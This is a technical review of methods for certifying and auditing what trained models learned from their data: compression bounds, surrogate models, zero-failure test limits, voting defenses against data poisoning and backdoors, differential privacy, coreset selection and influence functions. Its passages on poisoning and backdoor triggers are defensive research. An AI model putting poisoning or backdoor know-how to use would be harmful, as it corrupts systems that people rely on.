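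A certificate must hold with high probability, not just on average, but this loosens the bound only slightly. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) gives an explicit formula that bounds the error rate at 3.1% for a subset of 1,000 from 50,000 examples, with 99% confidence. Solving the exact equation behind the formula lowers the bound to 2.2%, just above the subset's 2% share of the data. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proves that the preference property alone cannot give a tighter bound than that equation.

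Garatti and Campi show that at any confidence above 50%, a valid bound that depends only on the complexity k can't be lower than k/n, where n is the number of training examples and k counts the subset plus any omitted examples that the model still gets wrong. To certify an error rate of 0.1% from 50,000 examples in this way, k must be at most 50. That may be possible for an easy task, but a chatbot that learned from only 50 dialogues would perform poorly.

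Bazinet and colleagues used Pick-To-Learn to fine-tune DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. On average over five runs, the subset contained 0.79% of the training reviews. The resulting models misclassified 5.6% of test reviews, compared with 4.2% for ordinary training, and the tightest certificate bounded their error at 13.9%. DistilBERT had already learned English from other text, and the certificate treats that training as given, so the subset represents only the fine-tuning data.

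Paccagnan and colleagues designed Pick-To-Learn for cases where data is scarce. Their experiments on handwritten digits use only 1,000 training images at a time, so holding some back for a test makes the model noticeably worse. A developer with billions of documents can hold back 50,000 without noticeably harming the model. Pick-To-Learn also retrains the model each time it adds an example or a small batch, which is infeasible for pre-training a large language model. And it certifies the model it builds, whereas the auditor wants to know about a target model that somebody else has already trained.

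### From a surrogate model to the target model

Bazinet and colleagues cross this gap with a surrogate model, a second model that is easier to certify. The argument is short. Whenever the target model is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong as well, or the two give different answers. So

error of the target ≤ error of the surrogate + rate at which the two models disagree.

Sample compression bounds the surrogate's error. The auditor bounds the disagreement between the surrogate and the target model by running both on fresh inputs and counting how often their answers differ. The inputs don't need labels, since it doesn't matter which model is right. This works however the target model was designed or trained, as long as the fresh inputs were not part of the training data.

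The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For MNIST, they measured disagreement on 10,800 images. The surrogates had the same kind of network as the target and were trained on subsets that were chosen at random, by Pick-To-Learn, or by one of three heuristics. One heuristic spreads the subset evenly over the data, another keeps images that a network repeatedly learns and forgets, and the third keeps images near the boundary between two categories. The paper uses "coreset" for every subset not chosen by Pick-To-Learn, but this report counts those coresets as selected subsets. The table gives the upper bounds on the target model's error at 99% confidence.

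| How the surrogate's training subset was chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| By Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| By the best of the three heuristics | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| *Target model's actual test error* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

Even the weakest of these certificates gives a tighter bound than the earlier methods that apply to an unmodified network. One of those methods gave bounds of 87% and 91%, close to the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten categories. Another gave bounds of hundreds of millions of percent or more. However, the best certificates are still about three times the actual test errors.

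Part of the excess is built into the method, because the bound adds the surrogate's error rate to its rate of disagreement with the target, and a weak surrogate raises both. One CIFAR-10 surrogate, built by compressing a network's weights instead of its data, was wrong on 14.95% of test images, while the target was wrong on 5.84%. The two models therefore had to disagree on at least 9.11% of images, so even with unlimited data the bound could not have been lower than 14.95% + 9.11%, or about 24%. The actual bound was 35%. A surrogate can certify a low error rate only if it is nearly as accurate as the target, and such a surrogate is harder to find when the target is more accurate.

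The disagreement measure is also useful without a certified surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with copies whose weights they had stored at lower precision to save memory. For copies with four bits per weight, they could certify that the error rate differed from the original's by at most about 2 percentage points. If an auditor had already certified a limit on the original's error rate in some other way, they could add that difference to get a limit for the copy.

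### Why the random subset wins

A random subset wins because nobody looked at the data to choose it. The omitted examples are then an ordinary test set for the surrogate, and the term for the number of possible subsets disappears. With 50,000 examples, a random subset of 1,000 and 99% confidence, the slack falls from 22.4 percentage points to 0.7. The difference is even larger if the surrogate makes no errors on the omitted examples:

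| Subset of 1,000 from 50,000, no errors on the rest | Largest true error at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| Chosen by any method, general formula | 9.5% |
| Chosen by Pick-To-Learn | 2.2% |
| Chosen at random | 0.0094% |

The penalty for choosing the subset corrects for a real bias. A heuristic that keeps the hard examples leaves the easy ones behind, so a low error on the remainder may reflect the heuristic more than the model. Pick-To-Learn is the extreme case. It runs until the error on the remainder is zero, so an auditor can't use that error to judge how well the model will do on new data and must rely on the size of the subset alone.

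Random subsets can also be large. Using a random 20% of the 50,000 examples barely loosens the certificate, because 40,000 remain for the test, and a surrogate trained on 20% is much better than one trained on 2%. If a heuristic picks the 20%, the lowest error bound the general formula can give is about 47%, even when the surrogate makes no mistakes on the remaining examples. Heuristic subsets therefore have to be small, which makes the surrogates trained on them worse and increases their disagreement with the target.

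This is a problem for the idea of certifying a model from a cleverly chosen subset. The best certificate uses a subset that provides no insight into the data, and its guarantee comes from the 80% or 98% of the data outside that subset.

### What the subset adds to an ordinary test

An auditor who has fresh labeled examples can skip the surrogate and test the target directly. Suppose the 10,800 MNIST images used to measure disagreement had labels, and the target misclassified 0.50% of them, as on the official test set. A direct test would certify an error rate of at most about 0.7%, compared with 1.79% through the random subset. For CIFAR-10, a direct test on 9,000 labeled images with an observed error rate of 5.84% would give a bound of about 6.4%, compared with 17.36%.

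The surrogate helps when labels are scarce. The target model has already trained on the labeled data, so its accuracy on that data is little evidence of how well it will do on new data. A surrogate trained on a random 20% can be tested fairly on the other 80%. Measuring how often the two models disagree then extends the result to the target, and this requires only unlabeled inputs, which are usually easy to get. This could help a hospital that has plenty of new scans but no specialist to label them.

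For a disposition like inventing fees, this advantage mostly vanishes. The models answer in free text, and two honest chatbots will almost never use the same words. To measure disagreement, the auditor would first need a human or automatic judge to decide whether each answer contains an invented fee. But that judge could count the invented fees in the target model's answers directly, and the surrogate would only add its own errors to the total. Bazinet and colleagues suggest that their approach may extend to text generation through an existing bound that treats each token as a data point. That would again bound the loss, meaning how well the model predicts tokens.

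### Zero failures in m tests

Direct testing has its own limit, which matters most for absence claims. Suppose the auditor draws m inputs at random and the model never shows the behavior. If its true rate is p, and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^m. Rates for which this probability is below δ are ruled out at confidence 1 − δ. The largest rate that survives solves (1 − p)^m = δ, so

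p = 1 − δ^(1/m), which is slightly less than ln(1/δ) / m.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/m. At 99%, it is about 4.6/m. The table shows how many errors the 99% limit still allows in a billion uses of a model with a clean record.

| Tests without a failure | Largest rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
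| 10,000 | 0.046% | 460,000 |
| 1 million | 0.00046% | 4,600 |
| 4.6 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

After 10,000 clean tests, the auditor cannot rule out 460,000 failures in a billion uses at 99% confidence, or about 300,000 at 95% confidence. The model may well have no such failures, but the auditor can't distinguish that from a failure rate just under the limit. To certify that a billion uses will bring no more than one failure on average, the auditor would need more than a billion tests.

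The same arithmetic applies to every certificate that relies on omitted training examples. A random subset leaves n − k examples for the test, and if the model makes no errors on them, the upper limit on its error rate is about 4.6/(n − k). The limit is higher for a chosen subset. In the surrogate method, two models that agree on all 10,800 inputs might still disagree on 0.043% of new ones, and the surrogate's own error is added to that.

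The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor froze the model before drawing them. Ten thousand variations on one question are not 10,000 independent tests. If the developer repairs each failure and reruns the same tests until they all pass, passing shows only that the developer fixed those cases, and the formula no longer applies. The auditor needs a new sample after every repair.

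### Inputs from another distribution

Everything so far concerns new inputs from the same distribution as the tests. Littlestone and Warmuth make this explicit by using the same probability distribution to draw the sample and to define the error. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, the certificate remains true for the original one but may be irrelevant to the error rate in use.

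If the chatbot invents a fee whenever a customer mentions a certain discount code, and one test conversation in a million contains the code, a sample of 10,000 conversations will not include the code 99% of the time. The auditor then certifies an error rate of at most 0.046%, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.0001%. If the shop later prints the code on a flyer and 5% of customers mention it, the chatbot will invent fees in 5% of conversations. That is more than a hundred times the certified limit, even though the model has not changed and the certificate was correct for the earlier conversations.

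An auditor can extend the guarantee by assuming a limit on how much the distributions differ. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. After 10,000 tests without a failure, w = 10 gives a limit of 0.46% and w = 100 gives 4.6%. Once w passes about 2,200, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. In the flyer example, w is 50,000. If an input never occurs in testing, such as a date that has not arrived yet, w is infinite. More tests do not help then, because two models that differ only on such inputs pass every test with the same probability.

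When the tests are omitted training examples, the certificate applies to the distribution of the training data. The shop's dialogues are between customers and employees, and customers may write very differently to a chatbot. A language model trained on web pages is used on text that differs far more from its training data.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Another way to get a guarantee is to change training so that no small group of examples can have much effect. Researchers developed this approach to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content.

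An attacker who adds or deletes one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. That vote can move from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up b, the outcome stays the same after any r additions and deletions if r < (a − b)/2. The certificate covers one input at a time and holds whatever the examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also protects against backdoors, where the attacker also adds a trigger to the input, provided the trigger would not work without the poisoned training examples.

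Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added training images, and at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine. The numbers differ because a classifier needs more examples to learn CIFAR-10. Each voter learns from only its own part of the training data, so a harder task requires larger parts and leaves fewer voters. With fewer voters, fewer bad examples are enough to change the majority vote.

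The shop would face the same trade-off with its 100,000 dialogues. Suppose the chatbot only had to answer yes or no when a customer asks whether there is a fee. With 100 voters, even a unanimous "no" is certified against only 49 examples, so the 50 fee dialogues might still reverse it. With 1,000 voters, a result of 700 to 300 is certified against 199 examples, but each voter sees only 100 dialogues. If the dataset holds 3,000 honest answers about canceling, each voter sees about three of them.

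*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases this trade-off somewhat by cutting the data into more pieces and giving each piece to several voters. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, both voting schemes are already within a constant factor of the best possible defense when their voters use the most data-efficient learner.

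A chatbot that writes free text is harder to protect. The voters could choose each token by majority, and the whole answer would be safe against r examples if every vote was safe. One close vote between two synonyms would lose the guarantee for the exact text, even if either word would give the answer the same meaning.

Voting also doesn't remove the effect of a cause spread across many examples, and can make it worse. If each of 100 voters recommends whichever plan is more common in its own 1,000 dialogues, the 52% tilt toward the more expensive plan leads about 90 of them to choose that plan, so the chatbot will recommend it every time. The certificate correctly guarantees that changing any 39 examples would not change this answer, because no small group of examples is responsible for it.

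### Differential privacy

Voting limits influence on a single answer, while differential privacy limits influence on the whole trained model. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It applies to training procedures that involve randomness. Take any two datasets that differ by one example, and any property that a trained model might have. A procedure is differentially private with parameter γ if

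P(model has the property | one dataset) ≤ e^γ · P(model has the property | the other dataset).

To train a neural network this way, developers usually cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise to every update, so that the noise hides each example's effect. The version they use for neural networks adds a small constant to the right-hand side, and the calculations below leave that constant out.

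The property can be a disposition, including one nobody has thought to test. If training without a certain example has a 1% chance of producing a chatbot that invents fees, training with it has at most an e^γ · 1% chance. For r examples the factor is e^(rγ), because the auditor can add them one at a time and apply the bound each time. With γ = 0.01, the 50 fee dialogues can raise the probability from 1% to at most 1.65%. The bound also holds in reverse. If 90% of training runs with those dialogues produce a chatbot that invents fees, at least about 55% of runs without them would too, so the dialogues can't be the main cause.

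The exponential factor soon makes the limit useless. With γ = 0.1, the factor for 50 examples is 148, and multiplying 1% by it gives a limit of 148%, which rules out nothing. With γ = 1, five examples give the same factor. A smaller γ requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most on rare kinds of input that only a few examples could have taught it.

Even a small γ supports an absence claim only if the auditor already knows that the disposition would be unlikely without the examples in question. The guarantee bounds the ratio between two probabilities, so both could still be high. For example, private training on the shop's dialogues may not remove a habit that the pre-trained model already had. For the 52% tilt, an auditor would have to delete 4,000 dialogues to restore the balance between the two plans. With γ = 0.01, the factor for 4,000 examples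 is e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too large to rule out the model learning the tilt.

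## Experiments that retrain on a selected subset

Random subsets, which gave the best certificates, are also hard to beat at a more practical task, training a good neural network on less data. In the usual experiment, researchers choose a subset, train a new network on it and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on all the data. An auditor could safely study the subset or the new network, instead of the full dataset or the original network, only if networks with matching accuracy also behave alike in other ways.

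### How selection methods choose examples

Most methods follow one of four ideas:

- Coverage methods spread the subset over the data. k-Center Greedy repeatedly adds the example that lies farthest from all those already chosen, as measured in a network's internal representation. Graph Cut penalizes a subset whose examples resemble each other.
- Difficulty scores favor examples that a network struggles with. Forgetting counts how often the network gets an example wrong after having gotten it right. GraNd measures the length of the example's gradient early in training.
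- Gradient matching methods such as GradMatch look for weighted examples whose combined gradient is close to that of the full dataset.
- Loss trajectories show how an example's loss changes during training. Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, keep the examples whose changes correlate best with changes in the average loss on held-out data.

Most of these methods need a network already trained, at least briefly, on the full dataset, and their scores depend on that training run. Moser and colleagues warn that an example's forgetting count can change with the random seed.

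The selection method also affects whether rare examples stay in the subset. Nagaraj and colleagues find that the examples their method ranks lowest are typically atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. Dropping them can improve accuracy, but they might well include the 50 fee dialogues in the invented shop's data. A difficulty score could instead keep all 50, which would raise their share from 0.05% of the full data to 0.5% of a 10,000-dialogue subset. A model retrained on a selected subset could therefore lack a habit that the target model has, or learn one that the target model lacks.

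### Random selection as a baseline

*DeepCore* (Guo, Zhao and Bai, 2022) puts many selection methods into one code library and compares them under the same conditions. It trains ResNet-18, a standard image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with equal numbers of images from each category. The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% kept | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 50% | ImageNet, 10% | ImageNet, 30% |
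|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.7 | 75.7 | 93.3 | 52.1 | 64.1 |
| k-Center Greedy | 31.1 | 75.8 | 93.9 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| Graph Cut | 42.8 | 76.6 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 63.2 |
| Forgetting | 35.2 | 67.0 | 94.1 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| GraNd | 26.7 | 52.7 | 94.6 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| GradMatch | 30.8 | 61.5 | 92.9 | 45.9 | 52.7 |
| *All the data* | *95.6* | *95.6* | *95.6* | *69.5* | *69.5* |

With 10% of CIFAR-10, 13 of the 15 selection methods tested did worse than random selection, and the other two beat it by less than the variation between seeds. With 50%, ten methods beat random selection, but by at most 1.3 percentage points. On ImageNet, only the Forgetting method beat random selection at 10%, and no method beat it at 30%.

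The rankings also depend on details that have little to do with the data. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the top 10% of CIFAR-10, ranked by forgetting counts. It reached 72.7% accuracy when they computed the counts over 5 passes through the dataset, but 42.0% when they used 200 passes. With GraNd subsets of the same size, its accuracy was 52.7% when the scores came from another ResNet-18 and 70.1% when they came from a different type of network.

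Some selection methods do much worse when the data contains wrong labels. Moser and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison after mislabeling 10% of the images. With 30% of the data, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 84.5% under random selection and from 91.2% to 44.8% under GraNd. Mislabeled images can have large gradients, so a method that selects for large gradients picks too many of them. The resulting subset could help someone find label errors, but it represents the dataset poorly.

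Coreset theorems give little advantage here, at least on average. In *A Coreset Learning Reality Check*, Lu, Raff and Holt (2023) tested six sampling methods for logistic regression, including those of Munteanu and colleagues and of Mai and colleagues. They tried 25 subset sizes on eight datasets of 24,000 to 4.5 million examples, and repeated each experiment 50 times. No method was significantly better than uniform sampling at preserving the loss or at ranking new examples. Two versions of one method came closer to the full model's parameters, but that advantage disappeared with weaker regularization.

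With only eight datasets, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, and several clearly beat uniform sampling on one dataset of computer network traffic. The result is also consistent with the theorems, which give guarantees that hold even for the worst possible dataset. But it suggests why earlier papers reached more optimistic conclusions. They used at most three datasets each, often ones on which coresets happen to do well, and many compared their method only with other coreset methods. One of the oldest methods was among the best, but only one later paper had tested it, using a setting that turns it into uniform sampling.

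Random selection remains a strong baseline in more recent work. *Rethinking Coreset Selection* replaces each image's single correct label with a set of probabilities. This improves all selection methods, but random selection then does as well as the others or better. Such probabilities often come from a model trained on the full dataset, in which case the subset also carries information from the examples it leaves out.

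### Fine-tuning language models

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (*Rethinking Data Selection*, 2026) tested five difficulty scores on two language models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned the models on 1% to 75% of the data for three multiple-choice tasks. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best.

Pandia and colleagues attribute this to coverage. They grouped the training examples into clusters and measured how far each subset's distribution over the clusters was from that of the full data. Random subsets were always the closest, and models trained on closer subsets tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations between distance and accuracy of −0.71 to −0.90. Subset size may explain part of this relationship, because the correlations pool subsets of different sizes, and larger subsets tend to be both closer to the full data and more accurate. Pandia and colleagues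 also built a method that takes one example from each cluster. It did about as well as random selection on the three multiple-choice tasks. It beat random selection more often on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public post-training dataset that covers many subjects.

Other papers report larger gains from selection. *H-MSAE* (2026) used a coverage method that also weighs quality to select 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples. At three model scales, models trained on this subset beat both those trained on a random 50,000 and those trained on everything. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found a clear improvement over random selection in several settings, but only a small one when the pool of examples and the target task came from the same source. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that no single method dominates and that the gains shrink as the subset grows. Selection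 seems to help more when the pool contains many poor or irrelevant examples than when it already resembles the task.

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat the model trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. This improvement makes them poor substitutes for the target model in an audit, because a subset that represents the full dataset should reproduce its bad effects as well as its good ones.

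Selection for pre-training usually means cleaning the data. Moser and colleagues cite SlimPajama, the 627 billion tokens left after near-duplicates were removed from a 1.2-trillion-token collection. With so much filtering, it is hard to tell whether a model improved because the subset was representative or because the discarded text was bad.

### What matching scores can hide

In the Tülu 3 experiments, the conclusion depends heavily on the test. Pandia and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), BBH (reasoning problems), and HumanEval (short Python programming tasks). One of their difficulty scores, variability, measures how much the model's probability for the reference answer fluctuates during training.

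| Data used to fine-tune OLMo 2 7B | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 examples | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| The 500 with the highest variability | 61.6 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| A random 500 | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 |
| 12,500 chosen for coverage | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |

The MMLU score barely depends on the choice of examples. All 30 combinations of method and subset size scored between 59.6 and 62.7. Judged by MMLU alone, the 500 examples with the highest variability would seem as good as the full dataset, but none of the 30 combinations came within five points of the full dataset's score on HumanEval.

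An average can also hide differences within one test. Two networks that each get 95.6% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images right make 440 mistakes each. They could agree on every image or disagree on as many as 880, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. On ImageNet, a network with 69.5% accuracy could lose the ability to recognize six of the 1,000 categories, and its overall accuracy would fall by about 0.42 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.45 points between seeds in the DeepCore experiments. Moser and colleagues recommend that researchers also judge selection methods by the group of inputs on which they do worst.

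Most of these experiments compare only scores. Bazinet and colleagues counted disagreements between models, but only on inputs like the training data. Lu and colleagues used a type of regularization that sets many parameters to exactly zero, then checked whether the model trained on the subset kept the same features as the model trained on all the data. They tested three datasets with 24,000 to 126,000 examples and about 100 features each. The features closely matched only when the subsets were near the largest sizes tested, so a subset large enough to train a model that predicts well may still be too small to show which features the full model relies on.

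### Interpreting a trained model with fewer inputs

An auditor could avoid retraining by using a subset only as inputs for studying the unchanged target model. Interpretation methods usually feed many images through a network to find internal features that matter for its decisions. In *Deep Model Interpretation with Limited Data*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2024) studied three image networks trained on ImageNet and compared the features found with all the training images to those found with 5% to 50% of them.

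Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas used three interpretation methods. VEBI finds individual internal units that signal a category, ICE breaks a layer's activity into components, and Topic-based interpretation trains a small extra module to find meaningful patterns in that activity. To compare two sets of features, they aligned the sets as well as possible and measured the angle between the two sets' responses to new images, where 0° means the responses match perfectly. The table gives the range of average angles across the networks and selection methods, for subsets of 10% to 50% of the training data.

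| Interpretation method | Angle between subset and full-data features |
|---|---|
| VEBI | 0.2° to 1.9° |
| ICE | 29° to 37° |
| Topic-based interpretation | 60° to 70° |

The interpretation method mattered far more here than the way of choosing images, and random selection was again competitive. When Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas ran the methods on 95% of the images, the angles were close to those for 20%, so missing images can't explain most of the difference. The large angles for Topic-based interpretation suggest that it might find different features even if an auditor ran it twice on the same images.

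VEBI's small angles are weaker evidence than they seem. If VEBI finds the same unit with the subset and with the full data, the unit's responses are identical because the network has not changed. The comparison also leaves out layers where only one run found units, and it drops the extra units when one run found more than the other, so the angles do not fully reflect units the subset missed.

These results are still encouraging for common features. With 5% of the images, classification accuracy using the features from ICE was, on average, within 3.4 points of the accuracy using features from all the images. But the researchers chose images separately for each category, so even the 5% subset had about 64 images per category. The experiment doesn't test whether a subset would reveal a feature that responds only to something rare, such as a hidden trigger.

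### The same data with a different seed

Models trained on the same data can still differ, so an auditor needs to measure this noise floor before attributing a difference to the subset. The auditor can do this by training several models on the full dataset with different seeds and comparing their answers. Suppose two chatbots trained on all of the shop's dialogues make different decisions in 6% of test conversations. If a chatbot trained on a subset differs from each of them in 7%, the subset has added little difference beyond the noise floor, whereas a 20% difference would mean that the subset has changed the behavior.

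Accuracy alone gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. In the DeepCore experiments, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points for networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points for those trained on a random 10%. The larger figure also includes variation in which images were drawn. In the Tülu 3 experiments, models trained on random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% of the data scored 36.5, 31.1 and 36.4 on HumanEval. More data is unlikely to have made the models worse and then better. The choice of examples, randomness in training and the small test of only 164 problems could all have contributed to the dip.

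The auditor can count how many training runs produce a given disposition. If four out of ten runs on the full dataset produce a chatbot that invents fees, the data makes the habit possible but doesn't determine whether a particular chatbot has it. If five runs with different seeds all produce honest chatbots, the habit could still appear in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence, by the formula for zero failures in m tests. Lowering this limit to 5% would require 59 runs that all produce honest chatbots, which is too expensive for a large model. Even then, the auditor would only have an upper limit on how often training produces the habit, and wouldn't know whether the one run that produced the target model did.

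### Dispositions that the data leaves open

The seed can determine a disposition even when every model fits the data perfectly. Suppose the shop also wants its chatbot to decide on refunds. In the training dialogues, every customer either bought the item recently and has a receipt, in which case the employee approves the refund, or has neither, in which case the employee refuses. Let x₁ be 1 for a recent purchase and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if there is a receipt and 0 otherwise. A simple model computes the score

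w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

and approves the refund if the score is above 0.5. Training minimizes the squared difference between the score and the right answer, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

For customers with neither a recent purchase nor a receipt, the score is zero whatever the weights are, so these examples have no effect on training. For customers with both, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Its slope is the same in w₁ as in w₂, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum moves to 1, but their difference keeps its initial value, which depends on the seed. Weights that start at 0.2 and −0.2 under one seed end at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at −0.2 and 0.2 under another end at 0.3 and 0.7.

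| Customer | Score with the first seed | Score with the second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Recent purchase and receipt | 1.0, approved | 1.0, approved |
| Neither | 0, refused | 0, refused |
| Recent purchase, no receipt | 0.7, approved | 0.3, refused |
| Old purchase, receipt | 0.3, refused | 0.7, approved |

Both models have zero loss on every training example and on any test drawn from the same kinds of customers. They follow different refund policies, but their outputs differ only for kinds of customers that never appear in the data.

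One approved dialogue, weighted by the number of approvals, is a perfect coreset for this dataset because it reproduces the total loss exactly for every w₁ and w₂. But an auditor can't use it to find out which policy the target model follows, because the full dataset doesn't show that either. In the earlier example with two low points, the full data determined the outcome, and a sample could lose that information. Here, even adding back all the remaining examples would not help.

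The missing information is in the starting weights. In post-training, those come from the pre-trained model, so the chatbot's refund policy might come from web pages it was trained on before the shop's dialogues. A developer who kept the starting weights, the seed and the code could repeat the original run on the full data. In this simple model, training on a subset from the same starting weights would also give the same policy. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because small changes in the early updates can grow.

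Reading the training data can still help, because it may reveal that recent purchases and receipts always occur together. The auditor can then ask the target model about a recent purchase without a receipt. Finding such a question is harder with a real language model, because its training data contains countless features that almost always occur together.

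## How attribution scores are computed and how well they predict retraining

Counterfactual retraining takes too much compute to repeat for every group of examples an auditor might suspect, so researchers try to predict its results with attribution methods. They can then check the predictions by carrying out some of the training runs.

### The quantity to estimate

Let aᵢ be 1 if training example i is in the dataset and 0 if it is not, and let a be the list of these values. Let f(a) be a measurement of the model trained on that dataset, such as the probability that the shop's chatbot names a fee in reply to a particular message. The effect of removing example i is the change in f when aᵢ goes from 1 to 0. The effect of removing a group of examples is the change in f when all of their values go from 1 to 0 together. An attribution method replaces f with a formula that takes little compute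 to evaluate.

The seed also affects the result. If the same data produce a fee probability of 10% with one seed and 60% with another, no formula that depends only on the data can predict both. *MAGIC* splits a method's expected squared error into the error in predicting the average over seeds, which a better method could remove, and the variance around that average, which no method that uses only the data can remove. Most methods therefore estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average, but an auditor usually wants to know how one particular model would have turned out. *MAGIC* fixes the seed and the order of the data, so that each dataset leads to exactly one model.

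### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, learn the formula from training runs:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the input of interest.
3. Fit a linear formula, c + τ₁a₁ + … + τₙaₙ, that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset.
4. Test the formula on new random subsets.

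The number τᵢ is the score of example i. The formula depends only on which examples were present, not on what they contain. A penalty on large scores pushes most scores to zero, on the assumption that any one output depends on relatively few examples.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images. They recorded each network's margin on every image, meaning its score for the correct category minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random halves, the margins predicted by summing attribution scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins after retraining. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using the scores was enough to make the network misclassify them.

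A machine with eight GPUs can train about 40,000 of these networks a day, so 300,000 take about a week, and the same networks can be used for every image. *DsDm* (2024) points out that this kind of regression finds the best linear formula if there are enough training runs, but collecting them takes a lot of compute. Nobody can pre-train a large language model thousands of times, so other methods start from one trained model or a handful.

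### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what happens when one example counts slightly more in training. Let θ* be the trained parameters and φ the measurement. The argument assumes that θ* minimizes the total loss:

1. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero.
2. Raise the weight of example i from 1 to 1 + ε. This adds ε times its gradient ∇ℓᵢ to the total, so θ* is no longer the minimum.
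3. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss. Moving the parameters by a small step Δ changes the total gradient by HΔ. The new minimum is therefore at Δ = −ε · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.
4. This step changes the measurement by ∇φ · Δ.

Dividing by ε gives the formula in Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*:

influence of example i on φ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ · H(θ*)⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ(θ*).

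The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. H⁻¹ reduces that pull in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrain the parameters, and ∇φ converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the measurement. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted effect of removal is the negative of the influence.

### A worked example

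Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its estimate of the cancellation fee for an annual plan. It learns from four dialogues. In three, the employee says there is no fee, and in the fourth, the employee says the fee is $20. The loss on a dialogue with fee y is ½(θ − y)², so training ends at the average fee, θ = 5.

The $20 dialogue has gradient 5 − 20 = −15. Each dialogue adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 4. If the measurement is θ itself, ∇φ = 1 and the influence is 15/4 = 3.75. For a dialogue without a fee, the gradient is 5 and the influence is −1.25. The table compares these predictions with the results of actual retraining.

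| Dialogues removed | Predicted θ | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The $20 dialogue | 1.25 | 0 |
| One dialogue without a fee | 6.25 | 6.67 |
| Two dialogues without a fee | 7.50 | 10 |
| All three dialogues without a fee | 8.75 | 20 |

The influence function ranks the four outcomes correctly but underestimates every change because it uses the curvature computed on the full dataset. Removing dialogues lowers the curvature and gives each remaining dialogue more weight. With 100,000 dialogues, the error from removing one would be negligible.

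A datamodel makes a different error here. If we train on each pair of dialogues separately, θ is 10 when the pair includes the $20 dialogue and 0 when it doesn't. A score of 10 for that dialogue and 0 for the others predicts θ exactly for all six pairs. But removing the dialogue from the full set of four lowers θ by only 5, because one dialogue counts for less in a larger set. A datamodel's scores therefore depend on the size of the subsets it was fitted on, which is one reason Ilyas and colleagues fitted separate datamodels for subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of CIFAR-10.

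### Gradient similarity

Inverting H is hard for a large model, so the simplest remedy is to leave it out and use the dot product of the two gradients. A training step on example i with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇ℓᵢ, which changes the loss on a test example by about −η · ∇ℓ_test · ∇ℓᵢ. If the two gradients point the same way, the step lowers the loss on both examples. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training, and it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

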